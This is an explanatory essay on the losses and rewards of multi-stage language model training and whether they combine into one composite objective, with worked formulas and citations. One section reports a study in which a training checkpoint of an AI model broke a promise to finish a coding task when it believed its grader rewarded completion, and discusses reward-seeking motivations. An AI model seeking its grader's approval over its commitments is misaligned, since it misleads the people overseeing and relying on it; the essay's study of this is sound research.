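# Reconstructing the composite objective of multi-stage language model training

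## The stages of training and what a reviewer is asked to judge

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers set its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, by training it in stages. The network first learns to continue general text by training on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Later stages teach it to answer requests, favour some answers over others, solve problems that a computer can check, and refuse some requests. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) describe a training run as a sequence of pairs, with a dataset $D_i$ and an objective $J_i$ for each stage $i$, where each stage starts from the previous stage's final parameters.

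Each stage has its own objective, but the sequence as a whole has none. Someone reviewing a model's design can therefore understand the descriptions of all five stages and still not know what the developer optimized the model for overall. Published reports do little to help. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model of about 250 billion parameters, names four stages of post-training (everything after the general training on text) but describes the data compositions of the first two as outside its scope.

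The division of labour inside companies makes this worse. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) report that one team often runs fine-tuning on examples and another runs reinforcement learning, each with its own metrics, which makes it hard to tell which stage is at fault when the final model disappoints. They put hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters through both stages. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the score on mathematics benchmarks after the first stage explained only 43% of the variation in the score after the second. In another comparison, eight passes over the fine-tuning data gave better scores than two passes at the end of fine-tuning, but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. Approving each stage on its own metrics is therefore not enough for a reviewer to approve the whole pipeline.

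### Pretraining and mid-training

Pretraining minimizes the next-token loss, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give in the equivalent form of a likelihood to maximize:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens from the corpus $D_{\text{pre}}$, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before $x_t$, $P_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the corpus. The true next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the network gave it a probability of 0.05.

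Pretraining corpora are very large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company Reflection pretrained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. Pretraining produces the base model, which has a broad knowledge of language and facts but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Even at this stage, the textbook formula for next-token prediction leaves out part of what the optimizer works on. DeepSeek's developers added a term with weight 0.0001 that spreads work more evenly over the sub-networks to which the model routes its tokens. They also added a term for predicting one more token ahead, with weight 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 once the learning rate began to fall. NVIDIA kept a similar prediction term, with weight 0.1, when it fine-tuned the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*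 (2026). Such terms probably have little effect on the content of a model's answers.

Mid-training keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. The term has no agreed definition, as both Liu and colleagues and *OctoThinker* (2025) point out. The working definition in the former is an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, in which developers mix specialized text with general text:

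$$L_{\text{mid}}(\theta) = w\,L_{\text{spec}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

Both terms on the right are next-token losses, one on the specialized data and one on the general data, and the mixture weight $w$ is the share of specialized data. When $w = 1$, the practice is called continued pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long inputs as the usual aims. Reflection used two mid-training stages to bring Beam's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, to a million tokens.

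Mid-training seems to give a model a head start in particular domains. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, varied the mid-training mix, and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. In the largest model, a 20% share of code lowered the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and a 12% share of mathematics lowered the loss on grade-school maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851. A 5% share of general instruction data changed neither. These models are small by current standards, and the effects may not be the same size in larger ones.

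### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data are prompts paired with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Now $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens, and $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of pairs. The formula is the pretraining loss, but it counts only the answer's tokens. $\pi_\theta$ replaces $P_\theta$ because from here on it helps to see the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over whole answers to a prompt. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities.

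This stage teaches the model to follow instructions and respond in a given format and style. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model meant to run on a user's own device, the developers mixed synthetic and human-made examples of reasoning, coding, mathematics, general requests and tool use, and trained on each dataset about once.

SFT needs a person or another model to write a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe that safety, politeness and tone are hard to pin down in a single correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

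### Preference optimization, the reference model and the KL penalty

Preference optimization works from such comparisons. One pair in the survey's running example has the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that only the difference between scores decides how likely a preference is:

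$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is 0.73. Developers fit a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single score means nothing on its own.

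Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards answers with high scores. Without a brake, the policy can drift into odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

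The distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model, typically taken at the end of SFT. $D$ is the set of prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A larger $\beta$ penalizes divergence from the reference model more heavily.

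Suppose there are only two possible answers about the president, the reference model gives the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, three possible policies compare as follows.

| Share of the Ramaphosa answer | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
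| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Always giving the better answer scores no higher than not training at all, and the best policy gives it about 65% of the time. That share rises above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$ and falls to 23% with $\beta = 5$. The same reward can therefore produce quite different models depending on $\beta$, which a summary of the training may well omit. Because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ comes out of SFT, changing the SFT data also changes the objective of the next stage, even if the reward stays the same.

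Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same target without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty has a closed form, and trains on the pairs directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

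The average is over the recorded pairs. In the example, the policy at 65% has log-ratios of about 1.18 and −0.83. Half their difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, the preference probability that a reward lead of 1 implies.

Both routes assume that all the comparisons reflect a single scale of quality. But annotators differ in expertise, care and values, and the survey by Liu and colleagues leaves open whether a reward model should estimate average taste, a subgroup's taste, or something else. A developer has to choose, even if only by deciding which annotators to hire.

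### Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

Some answers need no judge. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), the data are problems with a known solution or an automatic test, the model produces its own attempts, and a check replaces the reward model. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(z,y) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\Big]$$

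where $z$ is the reasoning that the model writes before its answer $y$, $y^*$ is the known solution, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. For code, the condition is that the program passes its unit tests. The reasoning $z$ earns nothing by itself, so any reasoning that ends in the right answer collects the full reward. The formula also has no KL penalty. Developers can add one, and a reviewer has to find out whether they did.

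The stage adds skill at long problems in mathematics, code and similar fields, and it now takes a lot of computation. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors and generated more than 100 million rollouts, the answers or sequences of actions that a model produces during training. The gains seem to transfer only weakly to ordinary conversation, at least in smaller models. Bhaskar and colleagues trained four models on everyday requests with a preference-based reward and compared them with several models that others had trained for mathematics. The mathematics models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in chat and creative writing.

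Rewards in practice are more complicated than a check for equality. DeepSeek trained separate versions of its model for different levels of reasoning effort and gave each its own length penalty, so the reward depends on how long an answer is as well as whether it is correct. For tasks without an automatic check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model being trained as the judge, which scores answers against written criteria. The model's judging improves along with its answers, so a reviewer has no fixed function $r(x,y)$ to copy down for these tasks, because the scoring procedure produced different scores at different times.

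### Safety training

Safety training has no standard loss of its own. It is usually a set of examples, comparisons and rewards that developers spread over the stages above. Its place in SFT is visible in the public Tülu 3 collection, which, Bhaskar and colleagues note, holds a high proportion of jailbreak prompts, requests that try to trick a model into a harmful answer. In preference optimization, annotators can judge harmlessness alongside helpfulness. In reinforcement learning, developers can turn written rules of conduct into a reward, a practice that Yang and colleagues list among the rule-based methods. For any stage with a loss, one can write

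$$L_{\text{stage}}(\theta) = (1-s)\,L_{\text{other}}(\theta) + s\,L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

with $s$ the share of safety data in that stage; a reinforcement learning stage has the same form with rewards in place of losses. There are then as many values of $s$ as there are stages, and nothing obliges a developer to publish any of them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers safety training, including a round of reinforcement learning, in a separate chapter, dozens of pages after the one on post-training. Safety training is meant to make the model refuse or redirect harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Averaged over harm categories and conversation turns, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Beam's data and rewards must therefore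 contain some tradeoff between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, whether or not anyone chose it as a number.

### How current pipelines join the stages

The textbook order (pretraining, SFT, preferences, verifiable rewards) is only one pattern. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sorts the post-training of open-weight reasoning models into three types: SFT followed by reinforcement learning; distillation, where a smaller student model trains on a teacher's written reasoning; and merging, where developers directly combine the parameters of several finished models. Merging involves no training step, so it has no loss to write down.

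Several of the large models of 2026 use *on-policy distillation*. The student writes an answer, and at every token the teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next. In a common form the student minimizes

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

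which has the shape of the KL penalty, with a teacher in the place of the reference model and no reward beside it.

| Model | Post-training | Where the separate goals meet |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | One expert for agentic work, one for alignment | On-policy distillation into one model |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Domain specialists, each through SFT and then reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation, which replaced an earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage |
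| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | SFT, reinforcement learning over many domains, then twelve specialists | On-policy distillation from the twelve |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | SFT in two stages, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning together with distillation from several teachers |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | SFT, on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | One reinforcement learning stage with reward models, verifiers and task-success signals |

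The rows differ considerably in where a reviewer has to look for the balance between rewards. Muse Glimmer's developers had to combine different kinds of reward in one stage, so those rewards are weighted against each other, either explicitly or through the number of prompts of each kind. In DeepSeek-V4, the distillation step only trains the student to match its teachers. The rewards were applied earlier, when each specialist teacher was trained separately, and the balance between them depends on which teacher supplies the targets for which prompts, and how often.

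### What a design review asks

US banking regulators have spelled out what reviewing a model's design involves. On 17 April 2026 they issued the letter SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, makes "conceptual soundness" one component of validation. Reviewers of conceptual soundness assess and document the model's construction, the tests its developers ran, and its design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and selection of data. They should have the expertise to object, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed.

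The guidance covers statistical models such as those for credit risk. It sets no enforceable standards, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies to language models only by analogy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gave that analogy some encouragement in November 2026 with a framework for bank examiners that covers generative and agentic systems. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for these systems ("super intelligence" is the regulator's new term for AI).

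Two provisions of SR 26-2 fit language models fairly well. When a model's theoretical construction is impractical to evaluate, the Federal Reserve allows other assessments, such as interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models. And when a bank buys a model whose vendor withholds code, data or method, sound practice still includes understanding the model's design, development data and conceptual soundness. Most outside reviewers of language models are in a similar position to that bank, because complete public recipes such as the one for Olmo 3 are rare. They have particular difficulty reviewing the design. The reviewer of a credit model can check whether its one loss matches its stated purpose, such as estimating the chance of default. A language model also has a stated purpose, but it is trained with half a dozen losses and rewards and several unpublished weights, so the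 reviewer has to work out what to compare the purpose with.

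## What "the objective" can mean for a model trained in stages

The objective of a model trained in stages can mean at least three things. It can be the list of losses and rewards that the developer wrote, a single function that would have produced about the same model, or whatever the finished model tends to pursue. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others.

### Three meanings and the evidence for each

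The *written objectives* are the stages in order, each with its dataset, loss or reward, and settings, such as $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps. They are a historical fact about the run, and a researcher can establish them from the training code, configuration files and data records. A technical report is weaker evidence, because developers simplify when writing one.

The *composite objective* is a single function $F$ whose optimization would yield roughly the model that the whole sequence of stages yields. To make "roughly" testable, one can fix a set of prompts $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and require

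$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{final}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_F(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\pi_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's policy and $\pi_F$ is the policy that maximizes $F$. Without a further condition, such a function always exists: "be as close as possible to the finished model" is one, and it is useless. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make this point about a bottle cap, which is perfectly optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A composite objective therefore has to come from the written losses and rewards, with a small number of weights. The direct test is to train a fresh copy on $F$ alone and compare the answers. For a large model that could cost as much as the original training, so a reviewer will usually have to settle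 for experiments on small models, or for checking whether $F$ predicts what happens when a stage changes.

The *learned objective* is whatever goal or disposition the model has after training. Hubinger and colleagues use *base objective* for the criterion that training uses to choose among models. A trained model may also search possible outputs for ones that score well on an internal criterion, which they call the *mesa-objective*. A model that runs no such search has no mesa-objective, though it still has dispositions, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

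Good behaviour in training cannot show which objective a model has learned, because a model that pursues the intended task and one that pursues its grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on synthetic documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then gave both a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing the job. A late checkpoint from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, and a list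 of rewards would not have revealed that difference.

### The case for a composite objective

The argument that a model trained in stages has a composite objective, and that a reviewer should want to know it, needs four premises:

1. Each stage optimizes some function.
2. Those functions combine into one.
3. Training ends near the optimum of the combined function.
4. Knowing the function helps to predict what the model does with new inputs.

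**A training stage need not optimize any function.** Every stage comes with a formula, but the updates need not follow it. In reinforcement learning, developers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step of delay. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proved that a common update, which leaves out one of the two discounts that the theory requires, need not be the gradient of any function. Its counterexample has two decisions and a reward of 1 for getting both right. The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the chance of the right choice at each decision. If the update were a gradient, its two cross-derivatives would be equal, but they differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is zero only when $\gamma = 1$. In another of the paper's examples, the update drives the policy towards the worst one possible.

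This objection does not apply to the usual setup for language models, where a prompt gets a single scored answer. That setup is a one-step episode, and the update is a true gradient when an episode has one step or when nothing is discounted. The objection may apply to long agentic tasks with $\gamma$ below 1, so a reviewer should ask what value of $\gamma$ was used.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, several popular algorithms each perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of $p$, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The slope of that function is the weight the algorithm gives to a small improvement on the question.

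| Algorithm | Function it climbs | Weight at p = 10% | at 50% | at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (reinforces each correct answer equally) | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling (fine-tunes on the correct answers only) | about $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO (scores each answer relative to others in its group) | about $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

With a flexible enough network, all three have the same optimum, answering every question correctly with probability 1. Until the model reaches it, they give more weight to different questions.

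A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO with a penalty does not settle at the optimum of the standard KL-penalized objective, because it divides rewards by their spread and its penalty behaves like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of the South African president, the standard objective with $\beta = 0.5$ gives the better answer 65% of the time. For GRPO with the same reward, reference model and $\beta$, and large groups, the paper's analysis implies about 87%. Even ordinary gradient descent departs slightly from its stated loss. According to *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), with learning rate $\epsilon$ it follows the loss plus $\epsilon/4$ times the squared size of the gradient. So a stage usually optimizes some function,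 but a reviewer cannot assume it is the one in the report.

**The functions combine into one.** This is harder to defend. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, analysed one small step on a loss $L_1$ followed by one on a loss $L_2$, with learning rate $h$. To a good approximation, the parameters move in the direction

$$-\nabla\Big(L_1 + L_2 + \tfrac{h}{4}\|\nabla L_1\|^2 + \tfrac{h}{4}\|\nabla L_2\|^2\Big) + \tfrac{h}{2}\,[\nabla L_1, \nabla L_2]$$

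The expression inside the large brackets is a combined loss. The final term, a Lie bracket, changes sign if the two steps swap order, and in general it is not the gradient of any function. It is zero when following the two gradients in either order leads to the same point. Dherin expects it to be large when the data change sharply, as they do between stages.

Repeating the stages can remove the effect of their order. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) proved that a linear classifier trained on several tasks in a repeating cycle converges to the solution of the joint problem, even though training on each task alone would lead towards a different solution. But language models are not linear, and they typically go through their stages once. The result is more reassuring for a developer who interleaves the data of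 different stages than for one who runs the stages in sequence.

**Training ends near the optimum.** In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1.7-billion-parameter policies partway through reinforcement learning, changed how much the reward model rewarded headers, lists and similar features, and trained for 200 more steps. In theory, the average amount of a feature shifts by a multiple of the feature's covariance with the change in reward. At the optimum that multiple is $1/\beta$, which was 200 in these runs, but the measured multiples were between 41 and 49.

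Longer runs levelled off short of the optimum. This can be treated as the effect of a stronger penalty, with training ending near the optimum of a slightly different function, but the size of the extra penalty varied between tests. When the reward model rewarded formatting more, Wang and colleagues could fit the curves well by adding 0.0065 to $\beta$, which more than doubles the specified value of 0.005. In a later test, the extra term was 0.0029 after the reward was increased and zero after it was reduced, so no single correction would have worked for both.

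Knowing the reward function helps predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the two goals lead to different actions, and the reward function does not determine which goal the agent learned. It does rule out many other goals, since an agent that ignored both doors and red objects would have scored badly. That may be all a reviewer needs for inputs close to the training data, but it helps much less with unusual inputs, which matter most for safety.

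### Hard cases

Two models can have identical stage lists and behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reported such cases in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, where models that differed only in random seed did equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) still treats this variation as a neglected source of error in medical imaging. Such models have the same written objectives but different dispositions, so they can share a composite objective only if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is wide enough to cover both. Adding the seed to the stage list would distinguish them, but the seed is not part of what the developer was aiming at.

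Different lists of stages can produce the same final policy. In the president example, reinforcement learning against a reward model and DPO on matching comparisons would both end at 65% if each reached its optimum. The two models would have different written objectives but the same composite objective and observable behaviour, although their networks might compute the answers differently. Models trained with REINFORCE and GRPO may not match as closely, because even if both always answer correctly, they may favour different correct answers.

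The written list is hardest to interpret for a stage that stopped long before convergence. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the first response to an edit hardly depended on $\beta$. Early in training, the multiple is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, and $1/\beta$ determines it only later. The listed $\beta$ therefore has almost no effect on a model whose training stopped early, and a composite formula for such a stage should replace $\beta$ with one divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps.

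### Whether training objectives describe trained models

There is an older dispute about whether any training objective, composite or not, describes the model that comes out. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested optimizations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

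Training selects parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$. It never scores the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ directly, so any mesa-objective that produces high-scoring behaviour in training can survive. Once training ends, the model's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, although some people decide not to have children.

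In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner goes further and argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward intrinsically and above other things. He also argues that a reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, not a statement of how good an outcome is. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward reinforces the computations that led the robot to do so, which are probably about rubbish and bins.

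Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. In his view, theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy do not change this, because they assume more thorough exploration than any real agent attempts.

Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, and says he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. That is a large gap here, because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Others disagree more broadly. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms. The o3 results are also some evidence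 against Turner's expectation, but they don't refute it, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

The behavioral selection model, a framework from December 2025, recasts the dispute as a question about which motivations training would favour. A pattern of computation gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward. Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. At least three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum: seeking reward itself, seeking some long-term goal for which reward is useful, and a patchwork of narrow habits that together cover every case. The motivation the developer intended, writing correct code, earns less wherever a test is wrong. Which motivation prevails also depends on what the model was inclined to do before reinforcement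 learning, and on which patterns are simpler or quicker to run. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this idea in which more varied training favours reward-seeking. The framework works less well if early training permanently rules out some behaviours, because the model then never tries them and training can't reinforce them.

On all three accounts, a composite objective would describe the pressure that training applied. A reviewer could use it to decide which motivations to suspect in the model, and several would usually be consistent with it.

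### What training rewarded, and how strongly

A reviewer can ask which traits each stage rewarded and how strongly, which is easier than reconstructing the composite objective. One measure is the covariance between a trait's score $f$ and the reward $r$ among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt. The two with bulleted lists earn 0.8 and 0.6, and the two without earn 0.4 and 0.2. If $f$ is 1 for answers with lists and 0 for the others, the covariance is 0.10. Because it is positive, training should make lists more common. The same covariance appears in the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to traits during reinforcement learning. SFT has no reward, but a reviewer can compare how often a trait occurs in the example answers and in the model's own answers.

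This measure does not require the stages to combine or training to converge, and it predicts quite well. Wang and colleagues forecast the effects of their edits before training, using about 16 answers per prompt and the scores of the old and new reward models. Their forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases where the forecast had a consistent sign, and explained 82% of the size of the change in headers, lists and length. For three real upgrades of the reward model, they explained 66%.

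They also deleted a feature from an answer and recorded how far the score fell. This measures how much the feature itself adds to the score, and it explained only 50% of the response to the edits. Almost all of the gap came from length, where it explained 7% and the covariance explained 84%. A reward model that gives higher scores for headers also ends up giving higher scores to the long answers that contain them. Scoring the model's answers with a reward is therefore more informative than reading the reward's definition.

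Wang and colleagues also predicted which edits would most widen the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. Their ranking matched the observed one closely over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end of the 200 steps, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, although the forecasts for headers, lists and length still held. A reviewer who cares about real quality would therefore need to remeasure the covariances at several checkpoints within a stage.

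## When the stages add up to one formula

A reviewer can write down the exact composite objective if every stage after pretraining maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty, uses the previous stage's final policy as its reference model, and trains to its optimum. The final policy's probabilities are then the base model's probabilities multiplied by the exponential of the summed rewards, with each reward divided by its stage's $\beta$. Real pipelines violate at least one of these conditions, and usually several, but the formula helps to work out what each violation changes.

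### The optimum of a single stage

For a single prompt, which the notation leaves out, a KL-penalized stage maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy has a closed form. To derive it, write the reward as $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, which lets the two sums merge into one:

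$$J(\pi) = -\,\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it adds up to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z$ fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Putting $\pi^*$ back into the objective gives

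$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative everywhere else, so $J$ has exactly one maximum.

In the example of the South African president, with $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier for the Ramaphosa answer is $e^{2}$, or 7.39. Multiplying that answer's probability of 0.20 by 7.39 gives 1.48, while the other answer stays at 0.80. Dividing 1.48 by the total of 2.28 gives the 65% found earlier.

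Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the reward gap between two answers, divided by $\beta$, the sharpness factor. The odds of the better answer over the worse one are multiplied by $e$ to the power of that factor. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the multiplier is $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits, so the optimal model practically always gives the better answer.

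Korbak and colleagues read the closed form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is squared, as if two independent judges had both cleared the text. For most rewards, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is not the probability of anything, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) calls it a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing $\beta$, so the developer must still decide how much a reward should count.

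### Adding up the stages

In Bayesian updating the order of the evidence makes no difference, provided that each posterior becomes the next prior. The same is true of training stages if each one takes the previous optimum as its reference. Writing $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\propto$ for "equal after rescaling to add up to 1":

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta_1}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta_2} \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_N \propto \pi_0 \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i}{\beta_i}\Big)$$

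*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) proves this by induction for preference training in stages with the same $\beta$ throughout (though reversing its three stages gave worse results in practice). The final policy is also the optimum of a single objective:

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i(x,y)}{\beta_i} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

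This $F$ meets the requirement that a composite objective should come from the written rewards with only a few weights. Each stage has one weight, $1/\beta_i$, and the order of the stages does not matter because the rewards are added.

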